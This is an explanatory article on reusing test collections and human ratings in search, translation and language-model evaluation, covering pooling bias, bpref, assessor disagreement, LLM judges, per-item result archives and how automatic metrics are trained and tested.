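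Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the size of the collection. Ordinary engines give the highest ranks to documents that contain the words of the topic's title. A large collection has enough of these to fill the top 55 places, so relevant documents that use other words never reach the assessor. They also warned that the leave-out test can miss this bias. If all the engines in a pool work alike, few of them find relevant documents that the others miss, so the test has little to delete and the collection passes.

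### Changing the measure instead of the pool

Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, tried a different remedy, a score that ignores unjudged documents but still uses the order of the judged ones. They called it bpref, for binary preference:

bpref = (1/R) × Σ (1 − n / R)

R is the number of known relevant documents for the topic. The sum covers those that the engine returns, and for each one, n is the number of judged non-relevant documents ranked above it, counting only the first R of these. Suppose the new engine returns the topic's only two known relevant documents at ranks 1 and 4, and its one judged non-relevant document at rank 3. The first relevant document contributes 1 and the second contributes 1 − 1/2, so bpref is 0.75. The two unjudged documents don't affect it. Buckley and Voorhees replaced the inner R with R + 10 in their experiments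 because the plain formula is too coarse for topics with one or two relevant documents.

Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref by randomly discarding between 10% and 99% of the judgements and ranking the same systems each time. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0.9 means 5% of the pairs have swapped. They treat rankings with a tau above 0.9 as equivalent and see noticeable differences below 0.8. For bpref, tau stayed above 0.9 until only half the judgements remained in the least stable collection, and until only a quarter remained in TREC-8. MAP and the other standard measures were less stable.

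They also deleted documents from the collection, as happens when web pages disappear. Most rankings changed little until about half the documents had gone.

Deleting judgements at random is a lenient test, however, because the judgements missing for a new engine are concentrated on the documents that only it finds. The bpref measure is sound if relevant and non-relevant documents are equally likely to have entered the pool, and Buckley and Voorhees said that more work was needed before anyone relied on it for truly novel systems.

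### A twenty-year-old collection and neural search

Some researchers expected the 1999 judgements to be unfair to neural search engines, which can match meaning as well as words. To test this, Voorhees and colleagues merged the top 50 documents from three neural engines and two keyword engines with those from 52 TREC-8 runs that had never entered the pool, and had TREC assessors judge the 3,842 documents that had not been judged before. Only 158 (4%) were relevant. The researchers then ranked all 134 runs under the old and the enlarged judgements. For MAP, tau between the two rankings was 0.993, so about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of runs changed places.

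This is good evidence for TREC-8, but the neural engines had been trained on another collection, and two of them scored below plain keyword search. A better engine might find more of the relevant documents that the assessors missed, although Voorhees and colleagues think it unlikely that one could find enough to matter. Results on single topics are also less stable than the average across topics. On one topic, four newly found relevant documents lifted a neural run by 53 places.

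TREC-8 was also unusually thorough. Thirteen of the submitted runs were manual, meaning people had intervened, for instance by refining the queries. These runs contributed 1,131 relevant documents that no automatic run had added to the pools. When the researchers removed these documents and built new pools from the neural engines and the remaining TREC-8 runs, they recovered fewer than 100 of them.

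Pools with fewer judgements are less reliable for scoring new systems. *Building Reusable Test Collections* (Voorhees, 2020) distinguishes a fair collection, which treats the systems that built it equally, from a reusable one, which is also fair to later systems. TREC's emergency collection on COVID-19 began with about 280 judgements per topic, against roughly 1,700 for TREC-8. After a second round of judging, Voorhees rescored the 143 runs from the first round. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was still about 0.95, but one run moved 33 places on precision in the top five, so a researcher using the first release could have badly misjudged that system.

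### Changing the assessors

The tests so far treat the assessors' decisions as correct, yet two people often disagree about whether a document is relevant. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether this undermines the rankings. Two extra assessors per topic rejudged a sample of the documents. The overlap between assessors' judgements was only about 0.4, where 1 means identical. Voorhees then built many alternative sets of judgements, choosing one assessor's version for each topic, and ranked the systems under each set. NIST's *Stability of Laboratory Tests* gives the mean tau between the resulting rankings as 0.938, so only about 3% of pairs of systems changed order. A strict assessor lowers most systems' scores on a topic together, which changes the scores far more than the order.

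That result helped to justify having a single assessor per topic. But the topics in her study came with descriptions and notes on relevance, while many later collections have only queries from search engine logs. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the study on one of these, the 2019 TREC Deep Learning collection. Eight academics who work on search judged its 43 topics again, with two assigned to each topic.

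Without descriptions, they had to guess what the searcher wanted. One annotator read "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" as a question from a patient's worried sibling, while another imagined a reader who knew the medical terms and wanted only the link between the two conditions. Overlap with the original assessors was 0.15 on the collection's four grades of relevance, and between 0.45 and 0.48 when Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant or not. The rankings still agreed fairly well, with a tau of 0.88 to 0.90. (Their table lists the earlier study at 0.890 rather than 0.938.)

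The systems that moved most were those built on large language models or trained to imitate them. Parry and colleagues also scored their own annotators as search engines by ranking the documents by the annotators' grades. The annotators reached about 0.81 on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards placing the most relevant documents near the top of the first ten. The best engines already scored between 0.78 and 0.80. An engine that scores much higher may have learned one assessor's reading of ambiguous queries instead of becoming better at search, so the researchers argue that a test collection can expire.

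### Letting language models fill the gaps

Hiring assessors for every new engine is expensive, so many researchers now use a large language model to judge whether an unjudged document is relevant. For example, *Expanding Relevance Judgments for Medical Case-based Retrieval Task with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) adds judgements to a 2013 collection of medical cases using a model that processes both text and images. Other researchers use the model for all judgements and hire no assessors.

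The main evidence in favour of using model judgements is that they rank systems similarly to human judgements. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises a large comparison by Upadhyay and colleagues, who found that the two rankings correlated highly when averaged over all topics, but less so on individual topics. In Portuguese, the rankings agreed on some measures but not on precision in the top ten results.

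Critics mainly object that language models mark too many documents relevant and may favour search engines that resemble them. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the 2019 Deep Learning collection, four models given only the query marked 70.7% of the documents relevant, while the human assessors had marked 44.3%. On the 2020 collection the figures were 63.4% and 31.7%.

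Lenient relevance judgements can make a collection less reusable. If most of the pooled documents count as relevant, many documents outside the pool probably would too, and a new system will retrieve relevant documents that nobody has judged. Even so, the COVID-19 collection still passed Voorhees's stability tests, although assessors marked almost three quarters of the judged documents relevant for some topics. It passed partly because they had judged about 1% of all its documents for some topics.

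The problem is worse in a mixed collection. In the example above, human assessors judged all five of the old engine's documents, while a language model would judge two of the new engine's. If the model is more lenient than the assessors, the bias that pooling created against the new engine becomes a bias in its favour.

Keller and colleagues propose having a model write the missing description and notes first. With these, the share the models marked relevant fell from 70.7% to 59.8% on the 2019 collection and from 63.4% to 51.0% on the 2020 one, still well above the human figures. The four models also agreed with one another more. Human-written topics worked better on an older news collection, where one model's agreement with the assessors (Cohen's kappa) was 0.56 with the original topics and at most 0.44 with model-written ones.

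The second objection is circularity. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) point out in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* that an engine can rank documents with the same model a researcher later uses to judge them, so the model may simply confirm its own choices. Agreement across a hundred varied engines doesn't rule this out, because only a few of them may use that model. A biased judge could do the most harm among the leading systems, since Parry and colleagues found that engines built on language models change rank most when people judge again.

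Gienapp and colleagues instead train a small classifier for each topic on the judgements of the one assessor who handled it. The classifier copies that assessor's idea of relevance and labels only the documents the assessor never saw. The researchers hid some of the human judgements, let the classifiers fill them in, and compared the resulting ranking of systems with the true one. Spearman's rho, another rank correlation, stayed above 0.94. About 128 judgements per topic were enough for the classifiers to beat the rule of treating unjudged documents as not relevant, though their advantage shrank as the pools grew. The researchers chose topics with many relevant documents, at least 50 on the newer collections and 100 on the older one, so the method is less proven for topics with few.

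A more cautious policy is to keep language models out of the test judgements. *DSEBench* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a collection for dataset search, pooled the top 20 results of four engines. People made the 7,415 test judgements, and a language model made only the training judgements. A manual check found 73% of the model's decisions on relevance to the query correct before filtering and more than 85% after. Using only human judgements avoids circularity in the test, but the older problem of unjudged results remains, since Shi and colleagues also scored engines that had not contributed to the pool.

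On this evidence, model judgements are useful for separating better engines from worse ones in a large group, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two close leaders, particularly when one uses a model related to the judge. A release that includes model judgements should mark each judgement as human or machine-made, and give the model, version and prompt for the machine-made ones, so that later researchers can leave them out or replace them.

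### Why ratings of generated text do not carry over

Someone with a new translation system has no pool of human judgements to draw on. They may be tempted to copy an old system's average rating from an earlier paper and compare the new system's rating with it, which saves paying to have the old system rated again. Human evaluation is already scarce. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) found none in 55 of 82 papers on translation models at a leading 2025 conference.

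Copied ratings mislead for three reasons. The raters differ in strictness, as they did in the 2006 translation contest. The items also differ, so a system that scores 80 on simple news may score 65 on legal contracts. Finally, the scales differ. Zouhar and Kocmi's rating software alone offers a score from 0 to 100, a count of marked errors weighted by severity, error marks combined with a score, and a version in which a program marks suspected errors before the person starts. A 70 on the first scale has no fixed equivalent on the second.

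Scores can differ between annotation programs even when the same people use the same scale. Zouhar and Kocmi had ten bilingual people rate translations in two programs, switching every three documents and never seeing the same document in both. One translation system averaged 91.9 in the first program and 95.4 in the second. The margins of error overlap, and the three systems in the study kept their order. But if the lower score came from last year's paper and the higher one from this year's, many readers would take the 3.5-point difference for progress.

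### Rerunning, anchoring and fixing the method

The safest remedy is to run the old and new systems on the same new items and have the same people rate all the outputs in one campaign, preferably side by side. This avoids using old scores, but the old systems must still exist and rating them again costs money. A company may have changed or withdrawn a commercial translator since the first study. If the translator's old outputs survive, the researcher can run the new system on the old items instead, although this overstates the quality of a system whose training data contained those items.

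Anchor outputs are texts from an earlier campaign that new raters judge again. Suppose last year's raters gave system A's outputs 78 and system B's 70. This year's team has new raters judge those outputs again, along with the outputs of its new system, C, on the same items. Because the texts from A and B stay the same, a change in their scores must come from the raters or the method.

| System | Last year's raters | This year's raters |
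|---|---|---|
| A (anchor) | 78 | 70 |
| B (anchor) | 70 | 66 |
| C (new) | not rated | 74 |

C beats A by four points when the same raters score both on the same items, but comparing C's new score with A's 78 from the old paper would rank C below A. A's score fell by 8 points and B's by 4, so adding back the drop to put C on last year's scale gives either 82 or 78. This year's raters may also use a narrower range, since they put A and B only 4 points apart where last year's put them 8 apart. Stretching the scale to match would give C 86. Anchors can therefore show that the scale has moved and rank C against A and B, but two anchors cannot determine C's score on the old scale. A wider spread of anchors, from poor to excellent, would reduce the uncertainty. Anchors from old items also cannot correct for new items that are harder.

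A shared interface with fixed guidelines removes some of the variation at the start. The 2026 WMT contest uses Zouhar and Kocmi's software for its human ratings. In a small trial, five researchers took an average of 11 minutes to set it up, compared with 19 to 25 minutes for four other tools. The method of assigning items also matters, because a harsh rater who draws items at random may happen to see one system more often than the others. Another setting finds the best system sooner by collecting more ratings for those that are doing well, but this leaves the weaker systems' averages less certain. Fixed software does not remove differences between raters, so it works best together with one of the other two remedies.

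Each form of reuse calls for different files, and a publisher who plans for only one may make the others impossible.

| Later use | What the release must contain |
|---|---|
| Scoring a new search engine | The documents, the full topics, and every judgement, including "not relevant" |
| Testing whether a pool was biased | The original runs, the pool depth, and a list of the runs that fed the pool |
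| Filling gaps in the judgements | Guidelines, a code for each topic's assessor, and a mark on machine-made judgements |
| Rerunning old systems | The test items and a working copy of each system, with its settings and prompts |
| Re-rating anchor outputs | The outputs with item and system codes, the individual ratings with annotator codes, and the guidelines |
| Repeating the method | The software version and settings, the instructions, any training or attention checks, and the rule for assigning items |

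The "not relevant" judgements are easy to leave out because MAP and precision don't use them and they make up most of the file (about 82,000 of the 86,830 judgements in TREC-8). Without them, nobody can distinguish documents that assessors rejected from documents they never saw, and neither bpref nor the range from 0.40 to 0.80 can be computed.

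## Comparing reported scores by publishing per-item results

Human ratings from two campaigns are hard to compare because the raters and the scales change. Scores from automatically marked tests can also be hard to compare. Every model gets the same questions and answer key, but the software that runs the test can change, and an average score doesn't show whether it has.

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower there on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) than in Meta's own paper. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with four options each. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* scored the same models with three programs: the original code from MMLU's creators at Berkeley, Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), and the evaluation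 harness of EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, which the leaderboard used.

A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and the three programs used these probabilities differently. The Berkeley code took the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer. HELM took the most probable continuation of any kind, so a model that would have written "Zygote" got no point, even if it ranked the right letter above the other three. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together. The prompts also differed slightly, since the harness left out the line naming the subject.

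| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

On MMLU, LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower under the harness than under the original code, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 7 points higher, and LLaMA 7B scored about the same, so no fixed correction can convert scores from one implementation to the other. Falcon-40B beat LLaMA 65B only under the harness. Volunteers then rewrote the harness's MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began running all the models again.

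Saved outputs would have explained only part of the difference in scores. A file of HELM's answers would show which questions a model got wrong because it wrote something other than a letter. But rescoring those questions by the Berkeley method requires the probabilities of the four letters, which many logs leave out. Stanford CRFM reran the test instead. Its *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gave every model except Claude the same prompts, published all the prompts and predictions, and compared its scores with those the developers had reported.

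The problem has grown since models began to work as agents, inside software that lets them use tools. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) compares scores on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the computations in published research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% inside Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and 42.2% inside another program, CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% in Claude Code and 51.1% in CORE-Agent, so which model scores higher depends on the software.

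### A paired comparison

Even when two models ran under identical conditions, their averages give only a rough idea of whether one is better. Suppose model A answers 82% of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 80%. Another set of 1,000 questions would have given slightly different scores. The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. It is 1.21 points for A and 1.26 for B. A reader who has only the averages must treat them as independent, which makes the standard error of the gap √(1.21² + 1.26²), or 1.75 points. The 2-point gap is therefore about 1.1 standard errors, less than the 2 or so that researchers usually require.

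When two models answer the same test questions, their scores are not independent. With per-item results (each model's output and score on every test item), the reader can sort the questions by which models got them right.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 770 | 50 | 820 |
| A wrong | 30 | 150 | 180 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The 770 questions that both models got right and the 150 that both got wrong don't show which model is better. The models split the other 80 questions 50 to 30. If they were equally good, each would win about 40. McNemar's test measures the distance from an even split by squaring the difference and dividing by the total: (50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 400 / 80 = 5.0. Equally good models would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the gap is significant (p is about 0.03). The gap is √5.0, or about 2.2 standard errors, compared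 with 1.1 when calculated from the averages.

The same averages could also occur without a statistically significant gap. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, A alone would have been right on about 164 questions and B alone on about 144. The averages would still be 82% and 80%, but the statistic would be 400 / 308, or 1.3. A lead of 20 questions is significant only if the models differ on 104 questions or fewer, and readers cannot tell from the averages how many they differ on. The test accounts only for chance in the choice of questions. If A had a better prompt than B, the result would be just as significant, but the comparison would be unfair.

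Per-item results also let outsiders see where a system fails. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) describe a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but was wrong on 34.5% of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They also describe a breast cancer screening system that did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found. Burnell and colleagues want researchers to publish every recorded result for each system on each item. They cite an earlier count in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full.

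### Two archives and their records

Two archives presented in 2026 are meant to make such releases routine. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, launched Every Eval Ever in February to collect results of any kind, including averages copied from papers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, which collects only per-item results.

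| | Every Eval Ever | OpenEval |
|---|---|---|
| One record describes | One run of one model | One test item, with all models' responses to it |
| Models | 22,235 | 444 |
| Coverage | 2,273 benchmarks, about 230,000 results | Over 160,000 items, over 10.7 million responses |
| Per-item results | Optional, in a linked file | Always |

OpenEval is not the largest collection of its kind. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* holds 92.1 million responses to 8.4 million items.

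A record in Every Eval Ever lists who ran the test and whether they developed the model, built the archive record themselves or had no tie to either. It also gives the model, whether the tester ran it through a company's service or on their own machines, the settings, and the scores. Each score comes with its range and whether higher or lower is better, since 0.31 is a good result on a toxicity scale but a poor one on a coding test. The linked per-item file can hold each question's prompt, reference answer, model output, score and any error message.

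Contributors rarely have to fill in these records by hand, because converters copy the values from the log files of HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect AI (a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute). The conversion can introduce errors. For example, when a question in an EleutherAI log has no numerical score, the converter enters 0 and marks the answer wrong, so a missing score can look like a mistake by the model.

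A second program checks that the required fields are present and hold the right type of value. It also warns about likely duplicates, and a maintainer reviews the submission before accepting it. These checks don't establish that a score is true. Maintainers don't edit accepted records, because other people's analyses may rely on them. A correction is added as a new record linked to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a flag. Both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores are valid under these rules, and each is recorded with the software that produced it. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that copies scores to the models' web pages and flags a conflict if a different score is already there.

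Most records lack the information that would explain such a conflict. The table gives the average share of results with each field filled in, weighting each of the archive's 31 source formats equally.

| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source | 96% |
| Name of the metric | 77% |
| Number of items behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
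| Temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) | 23% |
| Maximum output length | 23% |
| Model size | 3% |

The gaps are larger when every result counts equally, with the service that ran the model missing or unknown in over 98% of cases. Much of the archive consists of numbers that contributors collected from papers, which seldom report such settings.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that joins these records to descriptions of the benchmarks and warns readers about missing information. Its collection holds about 102,000 results, less than half as many as Every Eval Ever, and 96.5% of them lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported a score. On average, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers had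 provided none.

For 98.2% of the combinations of model and metric, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually have nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues use that threshold for every test and ignore chance error, although two parties who each drew 100 questions at random from a larger set could easily differ by that much through luck. The 94 cases show that disagreement is common, but not how much of it comes from different methods.

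### Rerunning HELM question by question

Stanford publishes HELM's per-item results, and Batzner and colleagues used them to test how well such results can be reproduced. They ran three older open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each question's score with the published one. They matched questions by a hash of the prompt and its first correct answer, a short code that changes if any character in either changes.

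Of the 42 comparisons, 39 could go ahead. The other three all involved a benchmark that asks whether two product listings describe the same product. Both sets of records had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, but no question appeared in both. HELM draws its questions from a table with a fixed random seed. A newer version of the data library pandas put the table's rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different questions. Anyone who matched the records by number would have compared answers to different questions.

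The largest disagreement in the remaining comparisons was on a reasoning benchmark, where Pythia's published answers were all blank and scored zero. Pythia had begun every answer with a line break, which HELM treated as the end of the answer. The rerun used different software to run the model and produced answers that were not blank, a few of them right, so the published zeros reflected how the model had been run rather than its ability.

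On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched for each of the three models. HELM's settings for this test make the model choose its words partly at random, so two runs will differ even if nothing else has changed. If a model gets a question right with probability p, two independent runs agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that both are right or both are wrong. For p = 0.04 that is 0.0016 + 0.9216, or about 92%, so the observed mismatches are consistent with this randomness.

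Some smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and Batzner and colleagues could not explain them. Possible causes include numerical precision and the software that ran the model. Per-item results can show exactly which questions produced different results, but explaining the differences often requires settings that most records leave blank.

### Questions that fail to separate models

When many models have answered the same questions, researchers can also use the results to assess the questions. Psychologists have long used two statistics for this in school and aptitude tests. An item's difficulty index is the average share of the available marks that test takers earn on it, so a high value means an easy item. Its discrimination is the correlation between test takers' scores on that item and their scores on the rest of the test.

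Suppose four models score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on the rest of a test. A question that only the two best models answer correctly has a difficulty index of 0.5 and a discrimination of 0.89. If only the two worst models answer it correctly, the difficulty index is still 0.5, but the discrimination is −0.89. A question with negative discrimination is worth rereading because it may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in its key.

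*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* applies both statistics to 567 MMLU questions answered by 66 models from before November 2023 and to 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions answered by 72 models from after June 2024. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU that experts reviewed to remove faulty questions. A smaller share of its questions than of MMLU's had low discrimination, so the review seems to have helped. But some still failed to separate strong models from weak ones. The 86 hardest questions that any model got right had an average discrimination of only 0.06.

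Many others had become too easy, with models averaging at least 80% on 373 questions. On another 22, every model got the same score, so discrimination could not be calculated. These figures depend on which models took the test, though the results barely changed when the researchers resampled from a pool of 122 models or left out each developer in turn. However, models that share training data or descend from one another tend to make the same mistakes, which affects every such sample.

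Researchers can also look for groups of questions that the same models tend to get right. OpenEval's builders did this for a task in bAbI, an older set of simple reasoning puzzles. The task is meant to test deduction with questions such as "If sheep are afraid of mice and Jessica is a sheep, what is Jessica afraid of?" The questions fell into three clusters that largely matched their answers. All 240 questions whose answer was "sheep" were in one cluster, and 326 of the 332 whose answer was "wolf" were in another. Models therefore differed partly in which animals they preferred to name, perhaps because wolves are a common thing to fear. A model could raise its average score by favouring "wolf" without getting better at deduction.

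### Burden and patchy records

Apart from the risk that published questions end up in training data, the main objection to releasing per-item results is the extra work. Burnell and colleagues observe that researchers have had little reason to clean, document and maintain the files. Many also fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish the next finding before they do. OpenEval's builders reply that the model's responses already exist once a test has run, so a release needs no new computation, only conversion, checking and uploading, and shared converters automate much of that work. They concede that pooling files from many groups takes lasting effort and money.

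This is a good reply for anyone who has kept the logs, especially since Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the tests in their archive would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at mid-range prices or above. It doesn't help with older papers whose outputs nobody saved.

The archives hold only what people choose to submit. Five companies account for 23 of the 24 AI systems that appear most often in Every Eval Ever, and one website that collects research papers supplied 71% of the results. Batzner and colleagues expect errors and uneven coverage to continue. They accepted incomplete records and marked the gaps because a strict standard would have excluded most existing results. The archive is therefore useful for finding scores and spotting conflicts between them, but a paired comparison requires per-item results for both models on the same questions, and many records don't include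 them.

Human judgements fit these archives least well. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that their format only partly covers human preference data, such as the votes behind Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Each record describes one model, whereas a vote involves two models and the person who cast it. The per-item file has no dedicated field for an annotator's ID, so contributors would have to put it in an optional field for extra information. Simple verdicts are easier to store. Stanford AIMS Lab's *EVOUNA* page, part of the same data bank, contains human decisions on whether five question-answering systems answered each of 5,162 questions correctly, in the same grid of models and questions used for automatic scores.

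## Building and testing automatic judges on released human ratings

Human judgements fit awkwardly into archives of scores, but developers need them to build automatic metrics, the programs that score a system's outputs in place of people. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Download outputs that people have already rated, together with the source texts, any reference answers and the ratings.
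2. Build a scorer. One way is to train a neural network to predict the ratings. Another is to write a prompt that asks a large language model to rate each output, which makes the model an LLM judge.
3. Run the scorer on rated outputs whose ratings played no part in step 2.
4. Measure how closely its scores agree with the human ratings.

None of these steps requires new annotators, so researchers can use the ratings from one campaign for many metrics. The third step is the easiest to get wrong, because a scorer that has seen the test ratings can simply repeat them.

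### Agreement by system and by item

Researchers usually express agreement as a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line and 0 when they have no such relation. They can calculate it for whole systems or for single items, and the two results can differ widely. Suppose people and an automatic judge both score three systems' translations of three sentences from 0 to 100, with these invented numbers:

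| | A, people | A, judge | B, people | B, judge | C, people | C, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Sentence 2 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Sentence 3 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Average | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 |

To calculate the correlation by system, a researcher compares the judge's average score for each system with people's average rating. The averages match exactly, so the correlation is 1. For the correlation by item, the researcher compares the judge's nine individual scores with people's nine ratings and gets 0.06, which is almost no correlation. Each sentence has three pairs of translations, and the judge picks the one that people preferred in only four of the nine pairs. Its errors on single sentences cancel out in the averages.

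This judge could rank the three systems, but it would be useless to a translator trying to find the sentences that need correcting. The perfect correlation by system is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that scored at random would put three systems in the right order one time in six.

### Three kinds of human rating

The WMT translation campaigns have the longest run of released ratings. The WMT26 task page (2026) links to human judgements from every year since 2008. In the early years, annotators ranked competing translations. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the three methods that followed.

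| | Direct assessment (DA) | Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | Error span annotation (ESA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' task | Give one score from 0 to 100 | Mark every error with its type and severity | Mark every error with its severity, then give a score from 0 to 100 |
| Annotators | Mostly non-experts | Professional translators | Experts |
| Calculation of the score | None | Sum of penalty points, so lower is better | None |
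| Years | 2015–2023 | From 2020 | From 2024 |
| Coverage | Nearly 50 language pairs | Seven pairs by 2024 | Nine pairs in 2024 |

Direct assessment (DA) covers the most languages. Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues (2025), in *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages*, count about 1.29 million DA ratings in the pooled WMT data, the largest set they know of for training metrics. But crowdworkers gave many of these ratings, and Freitag and colleagues found that professionals ranked systems very differently than crowdworkers did. MQM ratings are more trustworthy but much scarcer.

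Error span annotation is a compromise: annotators save time by skipping the error types, but they still look for specific errors before choosing a score. In 2025 WMT used it for 14 of its 16 language pairs and collected two ratings per translation. The scale was labelled "broken" at 0, "flawed" at 33, "good" at 66 and "perfect" at 100 (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). In 2026 the organisers changed the method again and showed annotators three systems' translations at once.

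### COMET and MetricX

COMET is a widely used family of metrics from Unbabel, a translation company. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained three models, each on a different kind of human judgement: DA scores, MQM scores, and the amount of editing a person needed to correct each translation. The models agreed with WMT's 2019 human ratings better than any earlier metric did.

*Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes an automatic judge of translation quality. A multilingual language model turns each word fragment of the source text, the translation and a reference translation into a list of numbers. A second component merges these lists into one per text, and a small network converts the merged lists into a quality score. Training adjusts the network so that its scores come close to the human ratings or rank better translations above worse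 ones.

Juraska and colleagues at Google Translate trained MetricX-25 using only public WMT ratings from 2015 to 2024. They started from Gemma 3, an open-weight language model with 12 billion parameters, and changed it to output a single number instead of text. They trained it first on DA scores, then on an equal mixture of DA and MQM scores. In the second stage, they labeled each example with its score type so that one model could learn both.

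They left out the released 2021 DA ratings of translations into English, which they judged too poor, and added artificial examples of faults that are rare in the real data, such as a fluent translation of the wrong sentence.

The team also tested how much each kind of rating contributed. For pairs of English–German translations of the same text, the model agreed with people about which was better 50.4% of the time after training on DA alone, 54.7% on MQM alone and 55.7% on both in two stages. The professional MQM ratings therefore contributed more on this language pair than the cheaper DA ratings, which added about one point. Each model was trained only once, so a one-point difference could be luck.

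### Keeping training and test ratings apart

Juraska and colleagues divided the ratings by year.

| Year of the ratings | Use in building MetricX-25 |
|---|---|
| 2015–2023 (DA) and 2020–2023 (MQM) | Training |
| 2024 (MQM and ESA) | Choosing the best version of the model |
| 2025 (MQM and ESA) | Final test, run by WMT |

Splitting the ratings at random would be a less strict test than splitting them by year. Each WMT sentence has translations from a dozen or more systems, so a random split would put some translations of a sentence in the training data and others in the test data. The metric could then do well partly by memorizing which sentences are hard to translate. With a split by year, the test data has new sentences and new translation systems, as will the data the metric is later used on.

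The same team measured how much scores rise without such a split. Its second model, GemSpanEval, marks the errors in a translation. The team trained one version on error marks from 2020 to 2023 and another on those plus the 2024 marks for two language pairs. On Japanese–Chinese translations from 2024, the first version scored 25.3 out of 100 for overlap with the human marks and the second scored 37.1. Juraska and colleagues printed the higher score in grey because it mainly reflects memorisation. They judged the second version on English–Spanish, which they had kept out of its training.

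### The 2025 test

WMT's 2025 contest compared 48 automatic metrics on the new human ratings. For whole systems, Lavie and colleagues scored each metric on how often it reached the same statistical conclusion as people about a pair of systems. For segments, which were usually paragraphs in 2025, they counted how often the metric and people agreed when comparing two translations of the same text. The table covers the 14 language pairs with reference translations.

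| Scorer | Method | By system | By segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Counts character sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings, mainly WMT's from 2017–2019 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on WMT ratings from 2015–2023 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| Sentinel-src | Looks only at the source text, never at the translation | 0.509 | 0.193 |

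The LLM judges were the best at ranking systems but poor on single segments, like the judge in the invented example. Surprisingly, chrF, a simple metric from 2015 that is not trained on ratings, beat both trained metrics on both measures, although trained metrics had led in recent years.

Lavie and colleagues suggest several causes. The organisers had chosen difficult source texts, the segments were longer and therefore fewer, and the contest included more languages. Lavie's team also tried an older measure of system-level agreement and got almost the same results.

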